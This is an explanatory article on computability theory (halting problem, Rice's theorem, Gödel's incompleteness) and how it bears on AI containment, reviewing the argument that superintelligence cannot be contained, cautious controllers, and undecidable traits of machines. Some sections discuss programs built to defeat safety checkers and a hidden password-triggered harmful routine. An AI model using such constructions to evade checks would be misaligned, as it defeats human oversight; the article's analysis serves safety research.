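# Formally undecidable traits of intelligent machines and the limits of machine self-knowledge

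## Programs, proofs and questions no procedure can answer

Computability theory studies which problems a mechanical procedure can solve, given as much time and memory as it needs. Its founding results are mostly negative. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent system of axioms with enough arithmetic in it can neither prove nor refute some arithmetical statements. In 1936 Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that some classes of yes/no questions have no general method of solution. Many of these questions are about computer programs, so the theory also comes up in discussions of artificial intelligence. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, asks when it is logically possible to prove that an arbitrary machine is intelligent, contained or moral. Other authors have argued that for some traits of this kind it is never possible. A machine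 that reasons about programs may also have to reason about its own, which raises the same problem for self-knowledge.

Whether such arguments work depends on the exact wording of a handful of theorems, and small changes of wording matter a good deal.

### Turing machines and codes

A Turing machine is an idealised computer, simple enough to prove things about. It has a finite number of internal states, a tape divided into squares that are each blank or hold one symbol, and a head that reads one square at a time. It follows a finite list of rules. Each rule applies to one combination of current state and symbol under the head, and gives a symbol to write, a direction to move and the next state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* has a two-state example. In state 1 the machine writes 0, moves right and switches to state 2. In state 2 it writes 1, moves right and switches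 back. Starting from a blank tape, it writes 010101… forever. Other machines stop, or *halt*, for instance when no rule covers the current state and symbol. The output is whatever is then on the tape.

Turing machines are idealised to have an infinite tape and no time limit, so that no function counts as uncomputable merely because memory or time ran out. If no Turing machine can do a job, then a faster chip or a bigger disk won't help. But some computable functions can't be computed in practice, because they would need more memory than anyone could build from all the atoms in the universe.

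Turing arrived at the model by analysing what a person does when calculating with pencil and paper (in 1936 a "computer" was a person with that job). The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can compute whatever a person could work out by following fixed rules. Nobody can strictly prove this, because it equates an informal idea with a formal one, but every serious rival definition of computability has turned out to cover the same functions. Bédard's *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) lists equivalent systems, including Church's lambda calculus, Python, Conway's Game of Life and Minecraft. So "program" and "Turing machine" are interchangeable in what follows.

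Since a machine's rules form a finite list, one can write the list as a string of symbols and read the string as a number. Either the string or the number can serve as the machine's *code*. One program can then take another program's code as input, as compilers and virus scanners do. Turing used this idea to design a *universal machine*, which takes the code of any machine together with an input and reproduces step by step what that machine would do. A machine can also take its own code as input.

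### The halting problem

A class of yes/no questions is *decidable* if one program always halts and answers every question in the class correctly. For example, "Is n prime?" is decidable. A class is *semi-decidable* if one program halts and outputs yes exactly when the correct answer is yes, and may run forever otherwise.

The halting problem is the class of questions "does program p halt on input x?". It is semi-decidable because a procedure can run p on x and output yes if p stops. The difficulty is in confirming that p never stops. If p is still running after a million steps, it may be stuck in a loop or just slow.

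Suppose, though, that somebody offers a program H that settles every case. H takes the code p of a program and an input x, always halts, and outputs yes if p halts on x and no if it doesn't. Use H to build a contrary program C, which works like this:

- On input p, run H on the pair (p, p). In other words, find out whether p halts when given its own code.
- If H outputs yes, go into an endless loop.
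- If H outputs no, halt.

C is a program, so it has a code, c, and we can run C on c. If H outputs yes for the pair (c, c), then C loops, and H was wrong. If H outputs no, then C halts, and H was wrong again. H was supposed to be right about every pair, so there is no such H.

This argument does not depend on how H works. A more modest H, which is never wrong but sometimes runs forever without answering, cannot output yes or no on the pair (c, c), since either would be a mistake. So it runs forever, and C, which is waiting for its answer, never halts on c. Anyone who accepts that H makes no mistakes can therefore work out that C never halts on c, but H cannot output that answer. One can patch H by adding this case as an exception, but the patched version has a contrary program of its own. Bédard explains that programs can loop in ever more convoluted ways, and no fixed algorithm captures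 them all.

(Turing's own proof was slightly different. His machines printed the endless digits of real numbers, so a well-behaved one never halted, and he asked which machines go on printing digits forever. The halting version came later. Christopher Strachey published a popular informal proof, in terms of ordinary programs, in 1965.)

The yes and no sides of the halting problem are unequal. Emil Post proved in 1944 that a class is decidable exactly when both it and its complement are semi-decidable. If a program that confirms membership runs alongside one that confirms non-membership, one of them must eventually answer. Halting is semi-decidable but undecidable, so its complement, *never* halting, cannot even be semi-decidable. The same goes for another of Turing's problems, whether a machine will ever print a given symbol. Running the machine long enough will confirm that it does, but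 no general procedure can confirm, in every case where it is true, that it never will.

### Programs that use their own text

The contrary program had its own code because someone supplied it as input. Kleene's recursion theorem shows that a program can obtain and use its own code without this help. Stephen Kleene published the theorem in 1938 with little explanation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Recursive Functions*, and the standard proof is still famous for being short and mysterious.

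The theorem is usually stated for transformations of programs. Let f be any computable procedure that takes the text of a program, always finishes, and returns the text of a program. Then there is some program n such that n and f(n) behave identically on every input, though their texts may differ completely.

The proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* goes roughly as follows. For any program x, write b(x) for the text of this program: "on input y, run x on its own code; if that halts, treat the output as a program and run it on y." Producing the text b(x) only takes copying and pasting, so it always finishes, even if running x would not. Now let k be the program that, on input x, computes f(b(x)), and let n be b(k). On input y, n runs k on k's own code, which yields f(b(k)), or f(n), and then runs f(n) on y. So n behaves exactly as f(n) does.

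For a self-printing program, let f turn any text n into the program "print n". The theorem supplies an n that behaves like "print n", so n prints its own text. Such programs are easy to write in practice. Here is one in Python:

`s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)`

The first half stores a template with a gap in it (the `%r`). The second half fills the gap with a quoted copy of the template and prints the result, which reproduces the whole line exactly. There is no infinite regress because the program uses the same text twice, once as the template and once as the quoted copy.

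Printing its own text is the simplest thing the theorem lets a program do. Suppose a program g expects two inputs, a program text and some data, and let f(n) be the program "on input y, run g on n and y". The theorem then yields a program that, on input y, runs g on its own text and y. Depending on g, it might measure its text, simulate it or look for proofs about it. A programmer may therefore always include a line like "let t be the text of this program", which shortens the halting proof: C obtains its own text, runs H on that text and the current input, and does the opposite of what H predicts. The theorem guarantees that a program with its own text built in exists, but not that a program already running can find out what its text is.

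### Rice's theorem

Mathematicians use one undecidable problem to prove that many others are undecidable, by a method called *reduction*. Reducing problem A to problem B means giving a mechanical way to turn every question in A into a question in B with the same answer. If A is undecidable, B must be too, because a decider for B would give a decider for A.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice used this result to prove a large family of problems undecidable. A trait of programs is *semantic* if it depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and *trivial* if every program has it or none does. Rice's theorem states that every non-trivial semantic trait is undecidable.

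Bédard works through the trait "computes n + 1", that is, "halts on every number and returns the next one". Suppose some program S could decide, for any code, whether the program has this trait. To find out whether program p halts on input x, write a new program Q:

- On input n, first run p on x and ignore the result.
- If that run ends, output n + 1.

If p halts on x, Q eventually gets past its first line on every input and computes n + 1. If p never halts on x, Q hangs on every input and computes nothing. So Q has the trait exactly when p halts on x. Writing Q is mechanical and doesn't require running it. Given Q's text, S would therefore determine whether p halts on x. That would decide the halting problem, so S cannot exist.

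The general proof replaces "output n + 1" with the behavior of a program that has the trait in question. Take any non-trivial semantic trait, and assume that a program that loops on every input lacks it. (If the looping program has the trait, the same argument applies to the opposite trait, and deciding one decides the other.) Since the trait is non-trivial, some program r has it. Let Q be a program that runs p on x and, if that run ends, behaves like r. Q then has the trait if p halts on x, and otherwise loops on every input and lacks it. A decider for the trait would therefore again decide halting.

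So there is no general procedure for telling whether a program always returns an output, or whether it adds numbers correctly, and some authors have applied the theorem to "harmful" and "moral" in the same way. But the proof uses every one of the theorem's conditions. The trait must depend only on input-output behaviour. "Has fewer than a hundred states" does not meet this condition, and can be decided by counting the states. "Halts on input 0 within a thousand steps" doesn't meet it either, because a slower program with the same outputs may lack the trait, and it can be decided by running the program for a thousand steps. The class of programs must also include Q, whose first line may never finish.

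### One question at a time

Logicians use "undecidable" in two senses that are easy to confuse. So far the word has described classes of questions. Logicians also call a single sentence undecidable in a theory when the theory neither proves nor refutes it.

A class containing a single question, such as whether one particular program halts on one particular input, is always decidable. One program ignores its input and prints yes, and another ignores its input and prints no. One of the two is correct, and decidability requires only that a correct program exist, even if nobody knows which one it is. The same holds for any finite collection of questions, since a program can contain the list of correct answers. No undecidability theorem can therefore show that "does *this* machine have the trait?" is undecidable, however hard the question may be.

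This is in a sense a cheat, because a program that only prints "yes" gives no reason to believe the answer. People asking about a single machine want such a reason, and the strictest kind is a proof.

A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of inference, and a mechanical procedure must be able to decide whether a given text is a correct proof. Being a theorem is in general only semi-decidable, because a procedure can check every possible text in turn and stop if it finds a proof of the sentence. A sentence is *unprovable* in a theory when the theory has no proof of it.

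The undecidability of the halting problem implies that some true sentences are unprovable in any given theory that makes no mistakes about halting. If a theory proved every true sentence of the form "p never halts on x" and no false ones, a program could decide halting by running p on x while searching the theory's proofs for one that p never halts on x. Either the run would halt or the search would eventually find a proof. Since halting is undecidable, no such theory exists. So for every theory that proves no false sentences of this form, there is a program that never halts on some input although the theory does not prove it. Among facts about halting, a theory with basic arithmetic can fail to prove only those about programs that never halt, because the record of a run that halts amounts to a proof.

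Gödel had reached stronger results five years before Turing's paper. In the form given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, which includes a 1936 improvement by J. Barkley Rosser, they are:

- *First incompleteness theorem.* Any consistent formal theory in which one can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic is incomplete: there are sentences in its language that it neither proves nor refutes.
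- *Second incompleteness theorem.* No such theory can prove its own consistency (this one needs slightly more arithmetic).

A related theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, settles exactly which claims of its own soundness such a theory can prove.

Unprovability is always relative to a theory. A sentence that one theory leaves open is trivially provable in another that takes it as an axiom, so the first theorem doesn't show that there are truths nobody can ever prove, although people often read it that way. The theorems also don't apply to every theory. The theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication is complete and decidable, and Alfred Tarski proved the same for the elementary theory of the real numbers with both operations.

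Peano arithmetic is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. A competent student could write a program that goes through its proofs one after another and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. The program halts exactly if Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic, if consistent, cannot prove that the program runs forever. But Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of Peano arithmetic in 1936, using a stronger principle of induction that reaches into the infinite ordinals, and his proof shows that the program never halts. A one-line program can print the correct answer to whether this program halts, but whether that answer can be proved depends on the axioms one starts from.

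### The physical Church–Turing thesis

These theorems are about mathematical objects. Applying them to a machine in a data centre requires a further premise, the physical Church–Turing thesis, because Turing analysed human calculation and left open what a cleverly arranged physical system might do. The physical thesis is a much stronger claim than the original Church–Turing thesis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, some of the claims now called the Church–Turing thesis are at best very distantly related to what Church and Turing proposed.

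Fox states that a function is physically calculable if and only if a Turing machine can compute it. The harder direction to argue is that a Turing machine can compute every physically calculable function, and the argument relies on quantum mechanics. As far as anyone knows, every physical system obeys quantum mechanics. A quantum computer can simulate any quantum system, and an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, though it may need exponentially more time. So a future machine may be faster than today's, but whatever physical resources it uses, it won't compute anything that a Turing machine can't.

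The thesis is probably false as a claim about every physical process. Suppose someone checks at regular intervals whether an atom in a radioactive sample has decayed, and writes 1 or 0. If the decay is truly random and the record goes on forever, then with probability one no Turing machine could have produced the sequence. But nobody can use the sample to solve a problem. For this reason, *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis* (Piccinini 2011) defends a "modest" version of the thesis against the "bold" one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, the modest version counts a process as computing only if an observer can use it to get the values of a function specified in advance. Its inputs and outputs must be readable, its results must be repeatable, and the user must be able to choose the input. Someone must also be able to build the system and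 rely on it not to break down. The radioactive sample fails this test. The modest thesis is enough for the impossibility results because they only require a limit on checkers, and a checker has to be usable.

People have proposed several devices that would violate the modest thesis. Neural networks with infinitely precise, uncomputable weights would do so in theory, but setting the weights would already require the computing power that the network was meant to provide. The best-known proposal uses general relativity. In certain curved spacetimes, a computer can run for an infinite time along its own path while an observer on another path waits only a finite time for the result. The observer could send off a computer to run p on x and signal if p halts. If no signal arrived within that finite time, the observer could conclude that p never halts on x.

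Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, find that quantum effects obstruct this in every case they examine. In flat spacetime, for example, an observer can gain time on a computer by accelerating hard, but acceleration also heats the observer. If the observer can survive temperatures up to T, the speed-up over a time τ is at most a factor of e^(πTτ) in natural units, which is enormous for large τ but still finite. Similar bounds hold in various other spacetimes, including some that had looked suitable for solving the halting problem. Borsten and Kim leave out an "observer" that consists purely of information and travels as a light signal, an idea that is perhaps less outlandish for software than for people. Still, nobody has shown that any of the proposed devices could be built and relied on, so the modest thesis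 looks like a safe premise.

It is only the claim that physical machines can do no more than Turing machines, and real ones do less. A computer with a fixed amount of memory is a finite automaton, which Borsten and Kim note is strictly weaker than a Turing machine, however long it runs. The halting problem is decidable for such a machine if it receives no outside input. Because it has finitely many configurations, it must eventually either halt or repeat one, and if it repeats one it will loop forever. With 16 gigabytes of memory there are about 2 to the power of 137 billion configurations, so in the worst case running the machine until it halts or repeats would take too long to be practical, though it would work in principle. Applying the halting theorem or Rice's theorem to real machines means treating their memory as if it could always grow. This is reasonable for a program that can keep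 acquiring storage, but less obviously so for a fixed piece of hardware.

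## The argument that harm cannot be decided

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known attempt to draw a conclusion about AI safety from these theorems. A superintelligence is a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than the most gifted people. In a 2014 book, the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed ways of controlling one, such as cutting it off from the outside world or giving it good motives, and described how each could backfire. Alfonseca and colleagues assume a best case, in which people have isolated the machine perfectly and can test it before deciding whether to release it. They conclude that even then, no algorithm can verify in general that the machine is harmless.

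### The reduction to halting

The machine in their argument runs a program R on an input D, which represents the state of the world, and acts on the world according to the output. They define two functions:

- Harm(R, D) returns true if running R on D will harm humans, and false otherwise.
- Control(R, D) calls Harm(R, D), then blocks the run if the answer is true and allows it if the answer is false.

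Both must always finish. Suppose that somebody has written Harm. Alfonseca and colleagues then construct a program called HaltHarm, which takes as its input a Turing machine T and an input I for that machine:

- Run T on I.
- Then run HarmHumans(), a routine that harms humans and takes a finite time.

T computes in isolation, so running it harms nobody. HaltHarm therefore harms humans exactly when T halts on I, and Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) would return true in the same cases. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist. The proof of Rice's theorem uses the same trick, with "output n + 1" in place of harm.

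The proof works, and it covers more cases than the paper applies it to. The paper says Harm would have to simulate R in isolation, but the proof doesn't depend on this and applies equally to a Harm that only reads code. HaltHarm is also one fixed program whose input varies, so the common objection that nobody has to judge arbitrary machines doesn't fully answer the theorem. If a machine runs whatever program it receives and then acts, there may be no general way to tell which inputs lead to harm, even for that single machine.

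### Harm as a labelled instruction

The proof assumes that running T is itself harmless. This is questionable for a real computer, since a computation that never ends and keeps acquiring storage could do damage without ever reaching HarmHumans(). Stipulating that only the forbidden operation counts as harm fixes this problem. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) builds on the same reduction and makes this stipulation. Its forbidden operation is "opening the safe", which Pérez-Acle warns is a specified event and not a model of harm.

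It is not always clear what counts as harm in the real world. Fox quotes the philosopher Derek Leben, who asks whether insulting someone, lying to them or trespassing on their property counts as harming them, and how likely a harm has to be before it counts. Harm also depends on circumstances. The same recommended dose can cure one patient and kill another. Alfonseca and colleagues allow for this by letting D be the state of the world. If D contains everything relevant, harm may well be a function of R and D, but no checker could hold such a D. If D contains only what the machine's sensors report, the same R and D may end in harm on one occasion and not on another, and then there is no function for Harm to compute. These problems make harm difficult to predict, but they have nothing to do with halting.

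The theorem rules out exact prediction even in the easy case where harm is one clearly marked instruction, so a vaguer notion of harm is unlikely to help. But the easy case also limits the theorem's practical importance, because the obvious remedy there is to remove the instruction.

Many real programs have the same general shape as HaltHarm. A script that runs a test suite and then deploys the software, for example, takes its one consequential step, deployment, only if the tests finish. It is unusual for the first step to be an arbitrary computation, though that computation need not be exotic. Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is short and easy to read, but it is harmless if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody had proved when Pérez-Acle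 wrote.

### From harm to containment

The theorem is about programs in general. To extend it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the superintelligent program can simulate any Turing machine, that its inputs include everything such a machine could run on, and that its language contains the operation HarmHumans(). They conclude as a corollary that the containment problem is incomputable.

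The assumption is either too weak or unnecessary. A program could simulate any Turing machine on request, print the result, and never call HarmHumans(), even though its language includes that function. This program would satisfy the assumption, but Harm would be trivial to compute for it, since the answer is always false. A program that can run any computation need not do harm when the computation ends. If the corollary is only about a controller for all programs, it follows directly from the theorem without the assumption.

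The corollary also holds for superintelligent programs alone, provided that a harmless one is possible. Somebody could add a hidden routine to it that waits for a password followed by T and I, runs T on I, and then harms people. The program would be as capable as before on every other input, and no algorithm could tell for every T and I whether it would do harm. But this result concerns sabotaged programs, and implies little about a program whose developers were trying to keep it harmless.

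Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge published a reply the month after the paper came out. Their *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) argues that developers could engineer an AI not to execute arbitrary subroutines. Alfonseca and colleagues had quoted Turing's remark that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. CSER responds that people could in principle execute any program, yet hardly anyone would call them unpredictable in principle, because the programs they actually follow have some logic to them.

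This seems logically right, but it is harder to engineer than it sounds because AI agents already write and run programs, which is the situation Pérez-Acle studies. Still, running arbitrary code in a sandbox doesn't reproduce HaltHarm unless the agent also does something harmful depending on whether the code finishes. CSER acknowledges that complex programs may remain unpredictable in practice and regards this as a great potential source of risk.

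### Controllers that err on the side of caution

Control has to be both *sound*, meaning it never allows a harmful run, and *complete*, meaning it allows every harmless one. The corollary rules out a controller that always answers and is both sound and complete. It does not rule out a sound but incomplete controller, which blocks any run it cannot clear.

The simplest such controller blocks everything, which is safe but useless. A slightly better one blocks any program whose text contains HarmHumans(), assuming that a program has no other way to make the call. This controller blocks HaltHarm on every input, including those on which T never halts and HaltHarm is therefore harmless. Blocking it in those cases loses nothing, because a program stuck in T does nothing. There would be a loss only if the program did something useful while T ran in the background, such as answering questions.

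Running an unsafe program in isolation will eventually confirm that it opens the safe, but Pérez-Acle proves that no procedure can confirm, for every safe program, that it never will. Every sound checker therefore fails to approve some safe programs, and it is possible to construct one. The constructed program searches for evidence on which the checker would approve that very program, and opens the safe if it finds any. A sound checker can never approve it, so the search never ends and the safe stays shut, which makes it a safe program that the checker cannot approve. Pérez-Acle built such programs against four simple checkers, and each program consisted of the checker's own text plus about 940 characters.

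Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, reaches a similar conclusion using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given text. Hasan concludes that no fixed sound verifier can certify every compliant system of arbitrarily high complexity. A verifier can still certify some of these systems, since a plain search for a forbidden instruction can clear programs of any complexity.

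A cautious controller loses little usefulness by rejecting a program written only to defeat its checker, and it does not need to approve every safe program. Pérez-Acle suggests that it needs a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none it must refuse. Such a list can exist even where the exact set of safe programs is undecidable. For example, the eBPF verifier, which checks extensions to an operating system's kernel, admits the programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest.

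The number of safe programs excluded depends on the rule for admitting them. In Pérez-Acle's experiments with tiny finite machines, the crude rule "no forbidden operation anywhere" admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. More careful methods settled 98.2% of all programs of up to four instructions in a toy language, without a mistake. These programs are very small, and the figure for a superintelligent one could be far lower.

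A controller can also work without predicting what a program will do. As Alfonseca and colleagues define it, the machine affects the world only through its program's output, so a controller could let HaltHarm run in isolation and step in when the program tries to carry out HarmHumans(). If T never halts, the program never gets that far. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter that replaces any output a judge function disapproves of with an approved dummy, but loses some accuracy. *Containment Verification* (2026) offers a machine-checked guarantee about the code at the system's boundary, which holds whatever actions the AI inside chooses. Both approaches require someone to specify which actions are harmful, which may be very hard but is a different problem from predicting whether a program halts.

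### How small the error can be

Alfonseca and colleagues concede that, in the best case, a harm checker would have an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". They reason that people already deal with other incomputable problems, such as checking source code, by accepting approximate solutions. The version first posted under the same title (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) did not include this passage, and its abstract called "containment" impossible where the published version has "total containment".

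The concession is a little too generous. One of the two works they cite for it, *On Approximating Real-World Halting Problems*, deals with programming languages in which every computable function takes up at least some fixed share of all sufficiently long programs. Köhler, Schindelhauer and Ziegler prove that, for any error rate above zero, some algorithm gets halting wrong no more often than that at infinitely many program sizes. But they also prove that there is a fixed error rate above zero that every algorithm meets or exceeds at infinitely many sizes, so no algorithm can stay below that rate at all large sizes.

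An error rate can also be low for uninteresting reasons. Köhler and colleagues show that in one toy language with eight characters, the share of strings that are valid programs shrinks towards zero as the strings get longer, so the answer "never halts" is nearly always correct. In *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, Hamkins and Miasnikov (2005) give an algorithm that decides halting in almost all cases, but their proof depends on the model of computation.

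Other results rely on assumptions about running times. In *Most programs stop quickly or never halt*, Calude and Stay (2008) postulate a probability distribution over running times. They show how to compute, for any k, a time after which a program that is still running has, relative to that distribution, a probability below 2^(−k) of ever halting. The second work that Alfonseca and colleagues cite takes a related approach. Calude and Dumitrescu, in *A statistical anytime algorithm for the Halting Problem*, describe that work as using running times to define probability distributions on the halting programs.

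All of this concerns halting, and a low error rate for halting may not carry over to harm. Köhler and colleagues point out that algorithms can approximate some versions of the halting problem better than others, even when those versions are equivalent in terms of decidability.

A bigger worry is that these figures are averages over programs. Pérez-Acle drew 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe, and tested them by watching their first steps. With eight steps, the test wrongly passed 30.2% of the unsafe programs that were 24 instructions long. With 128 steps or more, it caught every unsafe program, whatever its length. But a program written to defeat a particular checker does so every time, and a superintelligence would not be a randomly chosen program. Averaging also gives blocking a calculator the same weight as releasing a program that causes a disaster.

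Alfonseca and colleagues observe that billions of programs already run on connected machines without any formal guarantee, and that people trust their phones not to start a nuclear war. They doubt whether this "practical safety" would extend to a superintelligence. The doubt seems reasonable, but they base it on how machine learning systems adapt, and admit that computability theory cannot settle it.

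### Recognising a superintelligence

They also claim that we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived. They base this on Rice's theorem, which they take to mean that any non-trivial property of a Turing machine is undecidable, and "display superintelligence" is one of their examples. But the theorem covers only semantic properties, which depend on the function a machine computes and not on its speed, so the argument works only if superintelligence is semantic. Fox denies that it is, because speed is plausibly part of intelligence.

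Even on the favourable reading, the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose that being superintelligent means giving the right answers to some fixed and extremely hard exam. This is a non-trivial semantic trait, and therefore undecidable, yet anyone could confirm that a machine has it by running the machine on the exam. Pérez-Acle proves a general version: a procedure can confirm a trait of visible behaviour in every machine that has it if and only if each of those machines produces a finite record that establishes the trait and belongs to some mechanically listable collection of such records. No procedure could rule out superintelligence in every program that lacks it, because a program that has printed nothing so far may be about to start. If superintelligence instead means outdoing humans at every possible task, no finite record could establish it either, but few people would wait for such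 proof before concluding that superintelligence had arrived.

Alfonseca and colleagues convey how hard containment would be by comparing it to the busy beaver problem. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that leaves the most symbols among all those with n states that start on a blank tape and eventually halt. No algorithm can identify busy beavers for every n. They note that the problem can still be solved for a given n, but the algorithm has to become more complex without limit as n grows. For n = 5, the record holder in 2021 left 4,098 symbols after 47,176,870 steps, and about forty other machines seemed to run forever, though nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the remaining cases with a computer-checked proof, which confirmed that the record holder was the busy beaver.

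## Traits of behaviour and traits of construction

Rice's theorem covers only semantic traits, a condition that Alfonseca and colleagues overlook. The oversight does not affect most of their examples, such as whether a machine accepts at least one input or exactly one (as a password checker might), because these traits depend only on the machine's answers. Superintelligence is a less clear case, and Fox, who builds on their paper, concludes that Rice's theorem does not settle whether intelligence, containment or morality is decidable. That conclusion is correct, but some of the arguments around it fail, and containment is undecidable for a different reason.

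### Traits as sets of machines

Fox defines a *trait* as any set of Turing machines. "Moral", for example, is the set of all moral machines, however "moral" is defined. Rice's original theorem is about sets of functions, which are coarser. Two machines can compute the same function in very different ways, and a set of machines can include one and leave out the other.

For any machine M, [M] is the set of all machines that compute the same function as M, meaning that they give the same outputs as M and run forever on the same inputs. A trait T is *semantic* if, for every machine M in T, T contains all of [M]. Otherwise, T is *syntactic*.

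The trait "doubles every number" is semantic, because any machine with the same outputs as a doubling machine also doubles every number. "Has seven states" is syntactic, because adding an eighth state that no rule leads to changes a seven-state machine into one that computes the same function but lacks the trait.

Rice's theorem applies to traits in this sense, so no program can decide for every Turing machine whether the machine doubles every number. *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) proves the same result for machines built from recurrent neural networks, which carry information forward from one step to the next.

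"Syntactic" is a slightly misleading name for everything else, because it suggests something that can be found in a program's text, but it also covers what happens while the program runs. Some syntactic traits are decidable, such as having seven states or, in an example from *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem*, running for at least seven steps on input 1776.

But a syntactic trait can still be undecidable. Moyen and Simonsen (2017), in *Computability in the Lattice of Equivalence Relations*, point out that every set of programs counts as a property, so there are uncountably many properties but only countably many programs to decide them, and most properties must therefore be undecidable. The same reasoning applies to syntactic traits alone. However, most of these traits have no finite description, so the argument is weak evidence about any trait someone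 might name.

### One procedure for each number of states

Fox wants a concrete example of an undecidable trait that is not semantic, and Proposition 4 gives one for each whole number n, namely having exactly n states and halting on every input. The proof goes roughly as follows. Suppose the trait is decidable for every n. Then there is a program H that takes a machine M, an input and a number n, and outputs whether M has n states and halts on that input. Counting the states of M is easy, so we could solve the halting problem by counting them and giving H that number as n.

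This proof has two gaps. One is that the trait is about halting on *every* input, while H decides halting for one input at a time. This gap is easy to fill. To find out whether p halts on x, one can write a program that ignores its own input and runs p on x. This program halts on every input if p halts on x, and on none if it doesn't.

The other gap is more serious. "Decidable for every n" means that for each n there is some program that works for that n. It could be a different program each time, and there need not be a single H that takes n as an input. In fact, if all machines share a fixed set of tape symbols, only finitely many of them have n states, because there are only so many ways to fill in the table of rules. Finite sets are always decidable, so with a fixed set of symbols each of the traits in Proposition 4 is decidable and the example fails. (Fox's definition of a Turing machine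 does not clearly fix the tape symbols. If machines can have as many symbols as they like, the trait may well be undecidable for some n, but showing this would take a different argument.)

The busy beaver problem is likewise solvable for each number of states, but no single program solves it for all of them. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) settles the five-state case by determining whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts when started on a blank tape.

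An undecidable trait need not be semantic. One example is the trait of having an even number of states and halting on every input. This trait is not semantic, because adding an unused state to a machine that has it makes the number of states odd without changing the function the machine computes. To show that the trait is undecidable, for any program p and input x we can build a machine that ignores its own input and runs p on x, adding an unused state if the number of states is odd. This machine has the trait if and only if p halts on x, so a program that decided the trait would also solve the halting problem.

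### Splitting a trait in two

To find a test that works for syntactic traits, Fox divides each trait T into two parts. The *semantic part*, sem(T), contains every machine M for which all of [M] is in T. The *syntactic part*, syn(T), contains the machines that have the trait even though some other machine with the same outputs lacks it. Theorem 8 states that if sem(T) is non-empty and syn(T) is finite and non-empty, then T is undecidable.

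If a program could decide T, a second program could decide sem(T). The second program would answer no for any machine in the finite list syn(T) and give the first program's answer for every other machine. But sem(T) is a semantic trait, and it is non-trivial because it contains at least one machine and leaves out those in syn(T). By Rice's theorem, no program can decide sem(T), so no program can decide T either.

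Theorem 8 is correct, but it rarely applies because programs are easy to pad. Suppose that M is in syn(T), and that adding unused states to a machine never affects whether it has T. Then M with any number of unused states is also in T. These padded machines all compute the same function as M, and some machine that computes this function lacks T, so none of them can be in sem(T). They are therefore all in syn(T), which must be infinite. An unused state doesn't make a machine less intelligent, less moral, or worse at keeping secrets. So for the traits that Fox cares about, the syntactic part is either empty or infinite, and the theorem does not apply.

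A trait with a finite syntactic part needs something like a size limit. For example, a rule might permit a program if it never outputs a forbidden word or if it is under a thousand characters long. The semantic part consists of the programs that never output the word, and the syntactic part consists of the finitely many short programs that do. People do write rules with exemptions like this, and Theorem 8 implies that no procedure can apply this one correctly to every program. The rule would be undecidable without the exemption too, since "never outputs the word" is undecidable.

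Another theorem drops the finiteness condition. Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang (2022), in *Intensional Kleene and Rice theorems for abstract program semantics*, attribute it to Moyen and Simonsen. A trait is undecidable if it includes every program for one function and excludes every program for another, however it treats programs for other functions. For example, the trait "doubles every number, or halts on input 0 within a thousand steps" is undecidable, although its syntactic part is infinite, because it includes every doubling program, however slow, and excludes every program that runs forever on all inputs. The theorem does not apply to a trait that requires speed, because such a trait never includes every program for a function.

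### Slow chatbots and late decisions

Fox treats speed using *resource measures*, an idea adapted from the computer scientist Manuel Blum. A resource measure assigns a number to each run of a machine that halts, and to no other run. There must also be a procedure for checking whether a given run uses exactly k units of the resource. Running time and memory are the main examples. A measure is *discriminating* if, for every machine, another machine computes the same function but uses more of the resource on every input. A trait is *bounded* by the resource if there is a computable function ξ such that no machine with the trait uses more than ξ(n) units on any input of length n.

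According to Proposition 9, every non-trivial trait that is bounded by a discriminating resource is syntactic. This holds for running time because adding a long enough pause to the start of any machine with the trait makes the machine exceed the limit and lose the trait, even though it still computes the same function.

Fox conjectures that intelligence, morality and superintelligence are all time-bounded, and supports each conjecture with an example:

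- *Intelligence.* Suppose OpenAI had released a version of ChatGPT that took a year to reply to any query. Its replies might be impressive, but the delay would plausibly affect how intelligent people thought it was.
- *Morality.* An autonomous bus with twenty schoolchildren on board has less than a second to choose between driving off a 400-metre bluff, hitting a cyclist at 30 km/h, and hitting a car full of elderly people at the equivalent of 65 km/h. If it deliberates for too long, it goes over the edge, which Fox considers the worst outcome. One late decision wouldn't make a machine immoral, but a machine that was late in almost every such case would hardly count as moral.
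- *Superintelligence.* A superintelligent machine must far surpass people at every intellectual activity, and some of these are races against the clock, such as bullet chess. Fox is more confident of this conjecture than of the one about intelligence.

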